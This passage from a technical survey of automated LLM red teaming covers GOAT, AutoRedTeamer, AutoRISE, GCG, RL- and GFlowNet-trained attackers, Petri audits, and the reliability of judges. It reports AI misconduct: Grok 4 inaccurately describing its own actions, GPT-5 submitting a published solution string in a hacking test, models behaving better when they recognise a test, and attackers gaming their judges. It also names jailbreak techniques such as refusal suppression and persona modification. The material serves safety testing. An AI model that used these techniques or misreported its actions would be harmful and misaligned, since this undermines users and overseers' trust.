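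In the independent condition, the attacker made N separate attempts without learning from earlier ones. In the sequential condition, it made N attempts in one session and could read the result of each before writing the next. OpenAI counted a task as a success if any attempt worked. The success rate rose with N in both conditions, but it was higher in the sequential condition, and the gap widened as N increased.

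In the notation used earlier, a sequential attacker writes each prompt as qₖ = M(x, Dₖ₋₁), where Dₖ₋₁ is the feedback from previous attempts. An independent attacker doesn't get this feedback and writes every prompt as qₖ = M(x), so its later attempts are no better informed than its first. More attempts improve its chance of success only because it samples more prompts from the same distribution.

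Feedback from the target can make an attacker's search much shorter. Suppose a target guards a four-digit PIN but reveals whether the PIN is higher than a given number. An attacker that keeps track of the answers can halve the range each time and find the PIN in at most 14 questions. Without them, it has to guess among 10,000 possibilities. The trained GPT-Red found a PIN with this kind of narrowing search.

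Part of the sequential attacker's lead may have come from the quality of its feedback. The testing tool can return the target's whole working record, comments from judge models, and the probabilities the target assigned to its words. Those probabilities could show that an attack was getting closer to success while the target was still refusing. An outsider attacking a commercial chatbot would usually see only the reply, and might gain less from working in sequence.

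Differences between the attackers help reconcile the 2023 and 2026 results. PAIR's attacker could only write another prompt, and it handled long histories poorly. OpenAI's attacker could edit a saved attack, write code to generate variants, and switch approaches within a session. The best split of a budget therefore depends on how well the attacker model can use a long history, and a tester can compare splits in small trials.

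### Attacks that unfold over a conversation: GOAT

PAIR and TAP search for a single message that works by itself. People who try to break a chatbot usually send it several messages in one conversation, and the chatbot's replies take the earlier messages into account. *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker built at Meta that also carries on a conversation with the chatbot.

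GOAT stands for Generative Offensive Agent Tester. Its system prompt describes seven known techniques, which the attacker model can use separately or together:

- Response priming dictates how the answer should begin, and refusal suppression forbids the stock phrases of a refusal.
- Topic splitting hides the request among harmless tasks. Dual response asks for a safe answer and an unsafe one, while opposite intent asks for a safe answer and then for its reverse.
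- A hypothetical places the request in an imaginary setting, and persona modification has the target play a character.

On each turn, GOAT's attacker model writes an observation about the target's last reply, a thought about progress towards the goal, a strategy, and the next message. The target sees only the message. For example, the attacker might note that the target accepted the fictional setting but left out the details, then decide to keep the setting and dictate how the next answer begins. Because the attacker assesses its own progress, GOAT needs no judge until the conversation is over.

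Pavlova and colleagues limited each conversation to five turns and held ten conversations for each of JailbreakBench's 100 requests. At least one conversation succeeded for 97% of the requests against Llama 3.1 and 88% against GPT-4 Turbo. These rates allow up to 50 messages per request, so they do not measure how often a single conversation succeeds. If each conversation independently had a 30% chance of success, ten attempts would be enough to produce a 97% rate.

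The GOAT paper compares its method with a rebuilt version of Crescendo, an earlier method that starts with a harmless question and escalates gradually. With the same attacker model and the same five-turn limit, GOAT beat Crescendo on every target, whether each method had one conversation to succeed or ten. The limit probably hurt Crescendo more, because gradual escalation takes time. In its successful conversations with Llama 3.1, GOAT usually opened with a hypothetical and used a wider mix of techniques by the last turn.

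Adding an eighth technique to GOAT takes only a plain description and some examples, with no retraining. A person still has to notice the technique and write it up.

### Adding new techniques: AutoRedTeamer

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) automates that job with two agents. The first, a strategy proposer, searches an academic database for recent papers on jailbreaking and scores each for novelty and reported results. It turns promising methods into code and proposes its own combinations. It reworks any new attack that succeeds in fewer than 30% of trial cases and adds those that pass to a library.

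The second agent uses the library to attack the target. Its memory holds past test cases and the attacks it chose for them, along with each attack's success rate and resource use. It also records the steps already taken on the current case. When a new case arrives, the agent looks up similar ones and sees which combinations worked. At the shop, it might learn that posing as technical staff works on requests for internal information but not on requests for refunds.

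The library began with four attacks designed by people, including PAIR, and the proposer added eight. On 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, another public test set, the full system succeeded with 82% against Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 60% for both PAIR and TAP. It reached 75% with only the four original attacks and 78% with only the proposer's. Adding the new attacks to the original four therefore raised the success rate on that model by seven percentage points, so much of the system's advantage over PAIR must have come from choosing and combining attacks that people had already designed.

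Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AutoRedTeamer had an attack success rate of 28%, compared with 4% for PAIR and 5% for TAP. A fixed jailbreak template written by a human expert reached 14% without any search. On GPT-4o, AutoDAN-Turbo had a higher success rate than AutoRedTeamer, 76% to 69%, but it used about 60,000 queries to develop its strategies beforehand, compared with 82 for AutoRedTeamer.

These query counts cover every call to a language model, including the attacker and the judge. By that measure, TAP needed 683 queries per request on GPT-4o. Mehrotra and colleagues reported 16, but they counted only queries to the target. The two tests also used different requests, but comparing the efficiency of two methods still requires checking what each test counts as a query.

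AutoRedTeamer can also write its own test cases from the name of a risk, such as "hate speech". Zhou and colleagues gave it 314 risk categories drawn from AI regulations and company policies. Its prompts succeeded 90% of the time against Llama-3-8B, compared with 21% for prompts that people had prepared for the same categories. This could help a tester who has only a list like NIST's twelve risks, though somebody would still have to specify that the shop's discount code is secret.

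### Rewriting the attack program: AutoRISE

In all of these systems, the attacker model works inside a program that its designers wrote in advance. The program determines how a technique becomes a prompt and which target receives it. In *AUTORISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) let a coding agent at Microsoft rewrite that program.

The agent, Claude Code, reads the results of the last run, writes down a hypothesis about what helped or hurt, and edits a single file of Python code. A separate test program, which the agent may not change, runs the file for five minutes. Three judge models from different companies vote on each attack. The test program then calculates a score:

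S = 0.6r + 0.1d + 0.1n + 0.1c + 0.1m

Here r is the share of attacks that a majority of the judges count as successful, d measures how much the prompts differ from one another, and n is the share of prompts unlike those of the previous three rounds. The last two terms measure coverage, where c is the share of harm categories with at least three successes and m is the share of target models with at least one. The agent keeps the edit if the score rises and otherwise restores the old file. Because 40% of the score rewards variety and coverage, the agent gains less from repeating one successful technique.

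Gautam and colleagues tested whether this freedom matters by running three versions of the agent against GPT-4.1 for 30 rounds each. The first could change only numbers, such as how often to use each technique. The second could also add techniques as text templates, and the third could change anything in the file. Their average success rates over the last 13 rounds were 46%, 64% and 79%. The best single rounds of the second and third agents were almost equal, at 83% and 85%, so full access to the code mainly helped the agent keep finding attacks after it had exhausted its early ideas.

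They then ran the unrestricted version against two groups of targets and saved 200 successful prompts from each run. Against the first group, which had weaker defences, role play and other techniques from the starting file supplied 90% of the successes. The ability to rewrite the program was more useful against the second group, GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, where the starting techniques worked only 1% to 2% of the time. The agent built two attacks that accounted for 97% of its successes against these models. One teaches the target a cipher and sends the request in code, and the other buries the request under a long series of harmless questions and answers.

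On five models that neither run had used to develop attacks, the first set of prompts succeeded 40% of the time on average, 17 percentage points more than the best existing set. The second set's gain of about 16 points on o4-mini is weaker evidence because the agent developed its attacks on that model. On GPT-5.2, the best defended of the five models above, the second set succeeded only 8.5% of the time.

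Individual prompts were also unreliable. When Gautam and colleagues sent the second set again, the overall rates were stable, but a given prompt worked only about 29% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini. If a developer replays a successful prompt once and the model refuses, that doesn't show that the fault is gone. The two runs together took about 15 hours and cost $116, more than half of it for the judges.

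### Token-level optimisation

Another family of attacks, token-level optimisation, changes individual tokens (words or parts of words) in the target's input and keeps the changes that make a forbidden answer more likely. The text it produces is not readable language. The best-known example is GCG, which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and uses the target's gradients to choose replacements for them. Gradients measure how a small change to the input would change the output, and calculating them requires the model's weights.

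The shop could not run GCG if it rented its model from another company, but the model's developer could. Chao and colleagues ran GCG for 500 rounds of 512 candidates each, or about 256,000 queries per request. A run took nearly two hours on a specialised processor, compared with 34 seconds for PAIR.

The strings GCG produces usually look like gibberish, which makes them easier to block. Chao and colleagues tried a perplexity filter, which rejects text to which a language model assigns very low probability. GCG's success rate against Vicuna fell from 56% to 3%, while PAIR's fell only from 88% to 81%. Readable attacks also tended to transfer better to other models. Of the PAIR prompts that had worked on Vicuna, 27% also worked on GPT-4, compared with 4% of GCG's.

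Token-level attacks may still find weaknesses that prompting misses, but the evidence is mixed. Mehrotra and colleagues found that GCG succeeded with 54% of requests against Llama-2, compared with 4% for TAP. Chao and colleagues report only 2% for GCG on the same model, though they used different requests and a different judge. OpenAI treats optimisation as a complement to attacks written by language models. Its paper lists PAIR and TAP among the optimisation methods, although neither needs access to weights.

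### Audits for misconduct that nobody requested: Petri

A model can also misbehave when no attacker has told it to. The shop's assistant might tell a customer that a refund has gone through when the payment system has returned an error. To look for this, a tester needs to create a situation where lying would be convenient and see what the assistant does.

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for such audits, in October 2025. A person writes a "seed", a short instruction on what to explore. An auditor model plays the users and, in the standard version, invents the tools and their results. It can also rewind the conversation and try another path. A judge model then scores the transcript for deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and other faults. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* reports that the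 first tests, on 14 models, found deception and whistleblowing. Petri also tests whether models cooperate with harmful requests, so it overlaps with the search for jailbreaks.

Audits of this kind are less informative if the target recognises the test and behaves better than usual. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two remedies. Researchers rewrote the seeds to include more concrete background and subtler temptations, and a classifier now checks each of the auditor's moves and sends it back for rewriting if it looks implausible. Together, these changes led to a median 47% drop in the rate at which Claude models showed that they recognised a test. The measure counts only cases where the model says so in its reasoning, so it misses unstated suspicion. The added realism also meant that some targets failed to notice the subtler temptations and never faced the choice being tested.

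That version had 181 seeds. Anthropic ran each with two auditor models and had three judges score every transcript, which produced 1,086 scores per target. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall. Grok 4 stood out for acting without instructions and then describing its actions inaccurately when users asked about them.

Petri 3.0 followed in May 2026, when Anthropic also handed the project to the non-profit Meridian Labs, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. Anthropic wanted the tool to be independent of any AI developer. The UK's AI Security Institute had already made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. Version 3.0 separates the auditor from the target so testers can modify either one. It also incorporates Bloom, which writes the seeds from a description of a behaviour such as sycophancy, according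 to Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*.

An add-on called Dish runs the audit inside real coding products, including Claude Code and Codex CLI. The target keeps the product's own system prompt and tools, so the auditor no longer has to invent them. The auditor still invents most of the tool results. When the target tries to read a file or run a command, Dish intercepts the call and the auditor makes up the result, as Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri* explains. An auditor that forgets which files it has already described can reveal that the scenario is a test. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* proposes planning the files, tools and system prompt before the audit begins to keep the auditor's inventions consistent.

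## Attacker models trained by reinforcement learning

A prompted attacker model's weights do not change during a search. PAIR, for instance, starts each search with an empty record, so anything it found in the previous one is lost. Reinforcement learning stores what the attacker finds in its weights. The judge's score for each attack serves as the reward, and a training program repeatedly adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attacks more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In most of the experiments below, the target stays fixed, but OpenAI trained GPT-Red against targets that were also learning.

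### The training objective

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, write the attacker's usual objective as a score minus a penalty. In the notation used earlier, training looks for the attacker model M that maximises

E[J(τ)] − β · KL(M ‖ M₀)

As before, M takes instructions x and generates an attack q, the target's run produces a trace τ, and J is the judge. J(τ) can now be any number, such as a classifier's estimate of the probability that a reply is toxic. E is the average over the instructions, attacks and replies that come up in training. M₀ is a frozen copy of the model that M started from, and β is the weight of the penalty.

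KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far M's probabilities have moved from those of M₀:

KL(M ‖ M₀) = the average of log(M(q) / M₀(q)) over the attacks q that M writes

The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically. If M writes a certain email half the time and M₀ would write it once in a thousand times, that email adds 0.5 × log 500, or about 3.1. Without the penalty, the attacker can drift away from natural language into gibberish that the judge happens to score highly.

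### DeepMind's 2022 experiment

Perez and colleagues attacked a chatbot built on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, or weights. The attacker was Gopher too, with a different prompt. For a judge they trained a smaller version of Gopher, with 1.4 billion parameters, to recognise offensive replies. The attacks were questions that might open a conversation, and the attacker generated them in four ways:

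1. In zero-shot generation, the attacker simply continued a list headed "List of questions to ask someone". Half a million different questions drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time, which made 18,444 failures.
2. In few-shot generation, the list already contained five of those questions as examples, and the program favoured ones that had drawn offensive replies. The failure rate rose, and the questions stayed about as varied.
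3. In supervised learning, the attacker trained on the zero-shot questions that had worked. It did about as well as with few-shot generation, but its questions were less varied.
4. In reinforcement learning, the attacker started from the supervised version and trained on the judge's score, with a KL penalty. At the lowest of three penalty weights, it drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time.

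The word "invisible" appeared in 78% of that last attacker's questions, most of which resembled "If you were invisible, what would you do?" The attacker trained with the highest penalty weight wrote questions that were about as varied, and about as good at drawing offensive replies, as those people had been paid to write for an earlier dataset. Perez and colleagues measured variety by how many word sequences a question shared with others. Neither the people nor any of the main methods did best on both variety and success.

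The model-generated questions also exposed different faults from the human-written ones. Of the 100 phrases most strongly linked to offensive replies, 37 never appeared in the human dataset. People more often provoked the chatbot with offensive questions, which made up 36% of theirs, compared with 2.3% for zero-shot generation and at most 19% for reinforcement learning.

Zero-shot generation was enough to uncover other harms. The chatbot repeated at least 13 consecutive words from its training data in 1,709 of its replies to the original half a million questions. A new heading about phone numbers produced 100,000 questions, and 3,206 of the replies contained a phone number. In one, the chatbot gave a hospital's number as its own. Perez and colleagues also had the attacker generate names of groups and questions about them, and the chatbot was more often offensive about white men than about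 Jains. In full conversations, one offensive reply made further offensive replies more likely. Changing the heading took a few minutes, whereas reinforcement learning would have needed a suitable reward for each new harm.

Perez and colleagues warned that both the attacker model and the judge model have biases. An attacker that seldom mentions a subject will seldom test it, and a judge can flag harmless replies or miss harmful ones. They suggested having a person or a second classifier check the flagged replies.

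### Why the attacks become alike

The "invisible" questions are an early example of mode collapse, in which an attacker model narrows to one or a few kinds of attack. The training objective encourages this. Suppose three kinds of email can get the discount code out of the shop's assistant. Posing as the technical team scores 0.9 on average, asking the assistant to translate its settings scores 0.8, and mentioning a friend's promise scores 0.1. An attacker that splits its emails evenly between the first two averages 0.85, while one that always poses as the technical team averages 0.9. An attacker that only maximises its average score would therefore use only that approach, and the shop would not learn about a second weakness that is nearly as serious.

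Hong and colleagues add that the objective does not reward the attacker for finding new attacks. Once a few attacks work, training reinforces them, and the attacker has fewer chances to find others.

The KL penalty softens this tendency. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), a paper on models that grade reasoning, gives the general formula for the best possible attacker under such a penalty:

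M*(q) = M₀(q) · exp(J(q) / β) / Z

J(q) is the average score of attack q, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add to 1. If the starting model uses the shop's three families equally often and β is 1, the best attacker uses them 42%, 38% and 19% of the time. When β is 0.1, the shares are 73%, 27% and almost 0%, and when β is 0.02, the technical team's share is 99.3%.

The penalty prevents mode collapse only in a narrow sense. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* argues that it rules out collapse because every option the starting model might choose keeps some probability, but that probability can be very small. At a β of 0.02, a thousand emails would include about seven requests for a translation and probably no mention of a friend's promise. A heavier penalty holds the attacker close to a model that may be bad at attacking. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement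 Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports a similar tradeoff in planning tasks, where variety keeps falling without the penalty, but a model trained with it keeps some variety and loses some accuracy. Hong and colleagues tried several values of β, and none produced attacks that were both effective and varied.

A collapsed attacker can still have a high success rate. In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) used plain reinforcement learning to train an attacker against Google's small Gemma-2b-it model. Its prompts were almost identical, and 98% of them worked. When Lee and colleagues tried these prompts on ten other models, the prompts worked 91% of the time on one and never on the other nine.

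Collapse can also set in gradually. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) rewarded an attacker only for success and compared the spread of its attacks with that of the untrained model. The target was also trained, but updated less often. Tava's criterion for narrowing was a clear loss of more than a quarter of the original spread. The attacks had not met it at the checks after rounds 4 and 8, but by round 12 all three runs had, with 61% to 63% of the spread left. The success rate was still rising, so a tester who watched only that would have missed the narrowing. In a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), updates to the target delayed the narrowing but did not prevent it.

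### Rewarding novelty

Hong and colleagues' remedy is to pay the attacker for attacks unlike its earlier ones. They add three terms to the objective:

E[J(τ) + λ₁B₁(q) + λ₂B₂(q)] − β · KL(M ‖ M₀) + λ₀H(M)

B₁ falls as an attack shares more word sequences with all the attacks so far. B₂ does the same for meaning, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. H(M) is the attacker's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probabilities, and each λ is a weight.

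At the shop, the first email from the "technical team" would earn its full reward of 0.9. If repetition lowered the reward for the fiftieth version by 0.2, that version would earn 0.7, less than the 0.8 for a first request for a translation. The memory of past attacks pushes the attacker to find new ones. Hong and colleagues found that the entropy term alone did little, because an attacker can choose at random among a few old attacks without finding a new one. Sampling the attacker's words more randomly also increased variety, but less than the novelty terms did.

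Their attacker was the smallest GPT-2 model, with 137 million parameters. Against Dolly-v2-7B, a much larger model trained to follow instructions, it drew more toxic replies than plain reinforcement learning did, and its attacks were more varied. It also found 196 prompts that drew supposedly toxic replies from Llama-2-7b-chat, whose developer had reported a 0% toxicity rate on a standard test.

The published examples cast doubt on that last result. When asked about playing college football, Llama-2 replied that college football was not a real or safe activity, and the judge rated the reply 51% likely to be toxic. It rated another reply, which told the user that a language model could not become a doctor, 94% likely to be toxic. Both replies are silly, but few readers would call them toxic. An attacker that searches for novelty will find new errors in the judge as easily as new faults in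 the target, so the 196 prompts needed checking by hand.

Other groups have had less success with novelty rewards. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the method found no prompt that worked against Gemma-2b-it or Llama-2-7b-chat. Lee and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the reward weights may need tuning for each model and task. Even so, a method that needs careful tuning is hard to rely on for a new target.

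### Generated goals and repeated attempts

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) splits red teaming into two steps. A language model first generates a long list of goals, and the attacker then learns to achieve whichever goal it receives. Much of the variety therefore comes from the list, which is generated before training can destroy that variety.

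Each goal has its own test of success. In one of their examples, the goal is to make the target say that the user has won a car, and the criterion is "mentions winning a car". A judge model reads the target's reply and answers yes or no to whether it meets the criterion. The judge's probability of "yes" is the reward. The shop could list its discount code, another customer's address and a changed delivery as separate goals and write a check for each.

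Attacks on different goals can still share one style. An email from the "technical team" might ask for the discount code one day and a customer's address the next. Beutel and colleagues therefore had the attacker make five attempts at each goal in training, with its earlier attempts in view, and rewarded later attempts for differing from them. To compare style alone, they removed from each attack's embedding the part that reflected the goals. The full reward is a product:

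R = success × similarity to an example attack × difference from earlier attempts × brevity

The similarity term applies only to the first attempt, where it ties the attacker to a different example for each goal. The difference term applies only to later attempts. The brevity term discourages the attacker from making attacks look different by padding them with irrelevant text. Multiplying the terms discourages the attacker from neglecting any one aim. With the other terms at 1, an attack that scores 0.9 for success and 0.1 for difference gets a reward of 0.09, while one that scores 0.6 on both gets 0.36.

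Beutel and colleagues trained attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 and used them to attack GPT-4 Turbo. The table gives their jailbreaking results, averaged over ten attempts per goal. A variety score of 0 means the attacks were identical, and higher scores mean they were more varied.

| Method | Overall variety | Variety of style | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one example, no training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
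| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Novelty rewards | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Generated goals, one attempt | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Generated goals, repeated attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| The same, rewarded for style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

The full method's success rate was 17 percentage points lower than that of plain reinforcement learning, but its attacks were much more varied. However, three training runs of the same method could differ widely, and the success rate for novelty rewards had a margin of ±42 points.

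The success rates also overstate how well the method works, because they count any reply that a general moderation classifier flagged. Beutel and colleagues found that attacks achieved their assigned goals 15% of the time for the version trained on single attempts and 3% of the time for the versions trained on repeated attempts. The reward averaged the moderation score with the score for the goal, and the attackers learned to raise the moderation score, which was easier.

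That problem did not arise in their other experiment, on indirect prompt injection, where the goal's own criterion was the only measure of success. The attackers trained on injections hidden in web pages, then faced new goals with the injections placed in the results that software tools return to the model. Prompting alone succeeded 2% of the time, while the trained attackers succeeded 32% to 42% of the time with nearly the same overall variety. This result is more encouraging for a business with specific things to protect, such as the shop.

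### Sampling in proportion to reward

A third remedy changes what training aims for. Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, learn to produce each attack with a probability proportional to its reward R(q):

M(q) = R(q) / Z

Z is now the sum of the rewards of all possible attacks. For the shop's three families, it is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 1.8. Dividing each reward by 1.8 gives shares of about 50%, 44% and 6%, whereas a maximiser would always use the first family. The average score falls from 0.9 to 0.81, but the shop learns of both serious weaknesses and occasionally of the minor one.

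Lee and colleagues trained attackers this way by minimising a loss, a number that measures the model's error:

(log Z + log M(q) − log R(q))²

The loss is zero when Z × M(q) equals R(q). If the attacker poses as the technical team 90% of the time, Z × M(q) is 1.8 × 0.9, or 1.62. That is above the reward of 0.9, so training makes those emails rarer. If it asks for a translation 8% of the time, Z × M(q) is 1.8 × 0.08, or about 0.14. That is below the reward of 0.8, so training makes those emails more common.

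The example treats each family as a single attack, but a real attacker samples individual texts. If there were a hundred times as many ways to mention the friend's promise as to make either of the other requests, that weak family would make up about 85% of the emails. Lee and colleagues control this by raising the judge's score to a power set by a temperature. At a temperature of 0.1 the power is ten, and the three original shares become 76%, 24% and practically zero. A low temperature therefore makes the attacker behave like the maximiser, while a high one yields many attacks that fail. They tried temperatures from 0.01 to 1 and found that the attacker tended to lose either variety or success.

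To solve this, they added a second stage. They saved every first-stage prompt that scored above set thresholds for toxicity and natural language, then went back to the original model and trained it to imitate these prompts, giving each equal weight. This took two hours, compared with nearly 42 for the first stage. The success rate against Gemma-2b-it rose from 12% to 85%. On the ten other models, between 23% and 77% of the prompts worked, so the prompts exploited weaknesses that many models share.

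In theory, GFlowNets and penalised reinforcement learning are closely related. If the reward in the KL formula is log J and β is 1, the exponential cancels the logarithm, and the best attacker samples prompts in proportion to J times the starting model's own probabilities. Lee and colleagues note a similar equivalence for text between GFlowNets and reinforcement learning with an entropy term. Much of the practical difference therefore comes from the choice of reward and how the attacker explores during training. Their GFlowNet also learned from stored attacks, so a good prompt could keep influencing the attacker long after it was found.

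*Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) reports that GFlowNets can collapse too. Z is the sum of the rewards of every possible text, which nobody can compute, so the model has to estimate it during training, and a poor estimate makes training unstable. Kwon and colleagues remove Z by comparing attacks in pairs. In the shop example, the attacker needs to learn only that a technical-team email should be 1.125 times (0.9 / 0.8) as likely as a request for a translation. They also ignore pairs with nearly equal rewards, since the difference may be noise in the judge's scores.

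Their other addition is a filter against gibberish. The judge gave some meaningless strings toxicity scores of 0.2 to 0.3, which was enough for the attacker to produce them instead of real attacks. Without any constraint on language, neither the old nor the new version of the GFlowNet found any successful attacks. The filter sets the reward to zero if the least probable words in an attack are too improbable.

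Kwon and colleagues generated 1,024 attacks with each method and grouped the successful ones by meaning:

| Method | Success rate | Distinct successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 92% | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning with a novelty reward | 37% | 4 |
| GFlowNet | 94% | 18 |
| Rainbow Teaming, a prompted search over set styles and topics | 66% | 33 |
| Jailbreak-R1, a larger attacker trained elsewhere | 7% | 75 |
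| Stable-GFlowNet | 93% | 134 |

Three of the methods have almost the same success rate, yet one found 3 kinds of attack and another found 134. The exact counts depend on how similar two attacks must be to be grouped together. A test that doesn't use grouping also suggests that the methods differ in the variety of attacks they find. After Kwon and colleagues trained the target to refuse the ordinary GFlowNet's attacks, 23% of the new method's attacks still worked. After they trained it to refuse the new method's attacks, 0.03% of the ordinary GFlowNet's attacks worked.

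Much of the improvement came from the filter. In a separate comparison, an ordinary GFlowNet with the usual penalty found 14 distinct attacks, and replacing the penalty with the filter raised this to 67. Adding pairwise comparison raised it to 108, and ignoring close pairs raised it to 121. The attacker and target each had only 1.5 billion parameters, so the ranking may not hold for current commercial models.

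Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, applied Lee and colleagues' two stages in English and Turkish at the telephone company Turkcell. An attacker that had only imitated example attacks succeeded 8% of the time, and the two stages raised this to 79%. Replacing the safety classifier used as the judge with another made the Turkish attacks more successful but less varied, and had the opposite effect in English. When they tried the attacks on a larger version of the target, the English ones kept working but the Turkish ones became much less effective. Ozcam and colleagues attributed this to the Turkish attacks being more alike.

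### An attacker for unfamiliar goals

All these attackers specialise to some degree, and retraining one for each new goal would be expensive. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (April 2026), NVIDIA researchers tested whether an attacker could learn to pursue goals it had not been trained on. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, on 15 goals that included insults, threats and software licence keys. They kept a second set of goals out of training, mostly about code, such as writing malware or importing software packages that do not exist.

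For each goal, a much larger model wrote specific examples, ways of disguising the request and five yes-or-no questions for judging the reply. During training, a judge model applied those questions, and the attacker received a reward of 1 for a success, 0 for a failure and −0.2 for output in the wrong format. To test the attacker on goals held back from training, NVIDIA replaced the judge model with garak's detectors, which are mostly scripts that search for patterns in the text.

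The trained attacker succeeded 85% of the time on the familiar goals, up from 34% before training. On the unfamiliar ones, it succeeded 29% of the time, up from 21%. Some skill transferred, but the gain shrank from 51 percentage points to about 8. Another version reached 38% on the unfamiliar goals, but it had done worse on the validation goals, so a tester would have had no reason to choose it in advance. Longer training made the attacker worse on some unfamiliar goals, which suggests that it was overfitting to the familiar ones.

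On a few held-back goals, success was zero both before and after training, partly because of flaws in the preparation. For one goal, the detector looked for an image link that would leak personal data, but the attacker's instructions did not always say that the link had to be an image. The malware detector checked only whether a reply contained code, so it could count harmless scripts as malware and miss code in languages it did not recognise. A better detector could raise or lower the 29%.

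The same detector had undermined an earlier attempt to train an attacker on malware alone. The detector served as the judge, and the attacker learned to ask for a "script for security purposes", which earned the reward without producing anything clearly dangerous. NVIDIA saw little of this once it trained on many goals with detailed questions. An organization using such an attacker would still have to describe its goal exactly and check that its own scoring script measured that goal.

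The general-purpose attacker did not solve the problem of variety either. Its successful attacks were slightly more alike than the untrained model's. In one configuration, adding a reward for variety increased both variety and success on the unfamiliar goals. But with the settings that had otherwise worked best, it caused training to collapse. NVIDIA had the resources for only one run of each configuration, so it could not tell how often either outcome would recur.

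## Judging and counting successful attacks

An attacker model learns to produce whatever its judge rewards, which is how NVIDIA's early attempt collected harmless scripts. Testers usually rely on a judge for their published success rates too, so its mistakes affect those rates. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, ran I-GCG, an improved version of GCG, against one small open model. The measured success rate was 6% with one language model as the judge and 88% with another following the same instructions. The judge also took part in each search, so some of the gap may come from the attacks themselves. Even so, either figure alone would give a reader little idea of how well I-GCG works.

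### Programs, classifiers, models and people

The simplest judge is a program that checks for an exact result, like the shop's scripts for outgoing mail and order records. Such a check gives the same verdict every time, and an attacker can't persuade it to give a different one. It fails when what it checks differs from what the tester cares about. For example, a simple search misses a leaked code if the assistant writes it with spaces between the letters. An exact check can also count a success when it shouldn't. In NIST's tests of hacking ability, an agent proves that it has solved a puzzle by submitting a secret string. GPT-5 found a published solution online and submitted the string from there, so its correct answer was not evidence of hacking skill.

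Most jailbreaks don't produce a fixed string that a program can search for. Early studies therefore searched for stock refusals, such as "I cannot help with that", and counted every reply without one as a success. In an example from Davis and colleagues, a model was asked for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent. The model instead warned parents to keep detergent away from children, but the program counted the reply as a jailbreak because it contained no stock refusal.

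A classifier learns from replies that people have labelled. HarmBench, the 2024 test set used in several of the experiments above, came with a version of Llama 2 trained to decide whether a reply carries out a particular harmful behaviour. Classifiers need little compute to run, but they can fail on text unlike their training examples, which attacks often produce.

A general-purpose language model can also judge replies if it has a rubric, or set of scoring instructions. StrongREJECT, another 2024 project, gives a refusal a score of 0. It rates any other reply for how specific and how convincing it is, and combines the ratings into a score between 0 and 1. A tester can adapt a rubric to a new goal in minutes, but the verdicts depend on the model that applies it, which may respond to superficial features. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested how models check whether answers are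 correct, rather than how they judge safety, and found that GPT-4o accepted replies containing only punctuation, such as a colon, up to 35% of the time.

People can take context into account, but they are slow and expensive. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025), a survey of jailbreaking, describes a procedure in which four experts score every text separately. People also disagree with each other. When three annotators sorted 400 replies into failures, partial successes and full successes, their agreement was 0.823, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. A judge that matched one annotator perfectly would therefore still sometimes disagree with the others.

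### How well judges match people

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges on those 400 replies and on another 330 that contained no outright refusals. Five of the judges need a general-purpose language model, and Mu used the same one for all five. JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each, agreed with people most often, on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. StrongREJECT's rubric agreed with them on 89.5% and 93.0%, and HarmBench's classifier on 88.3% of the first set. JADES's developers had built the first set, which could have favoured it, but it also did best on the second.

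When successes are rare, a judge can have high accuracy and still have a serious fault. Only 73 of the 330 replies were successful jailbreaks, so a judge that labeled every reply a failure would have been right 78% of the time. The JailbreakBench judge was right 85.5% of the time, but more than a third of the replies it counted as successes were failures.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reported much worse results when it compared four trained judges with human labels for 6,642 replies, produced by five attacks on four open models. On samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges were right little more than half the time. HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's replies to unaltered harmful requests. Combining judges did not solve the problem, because on some topics they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

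The two results conflict less than they seem to, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected human labels only for replies that a version of StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful. This filter removed the obvious refusals and left many of the replies that judges are most likely to misclassify. The four judges would probably do much better than chance on ordinary replies. But an attack that tries thousands of prompts and keeps whatever its judge flags filters replies in a similar way, so the near-chance result may be the better guide to the accuracy of its reported successes.

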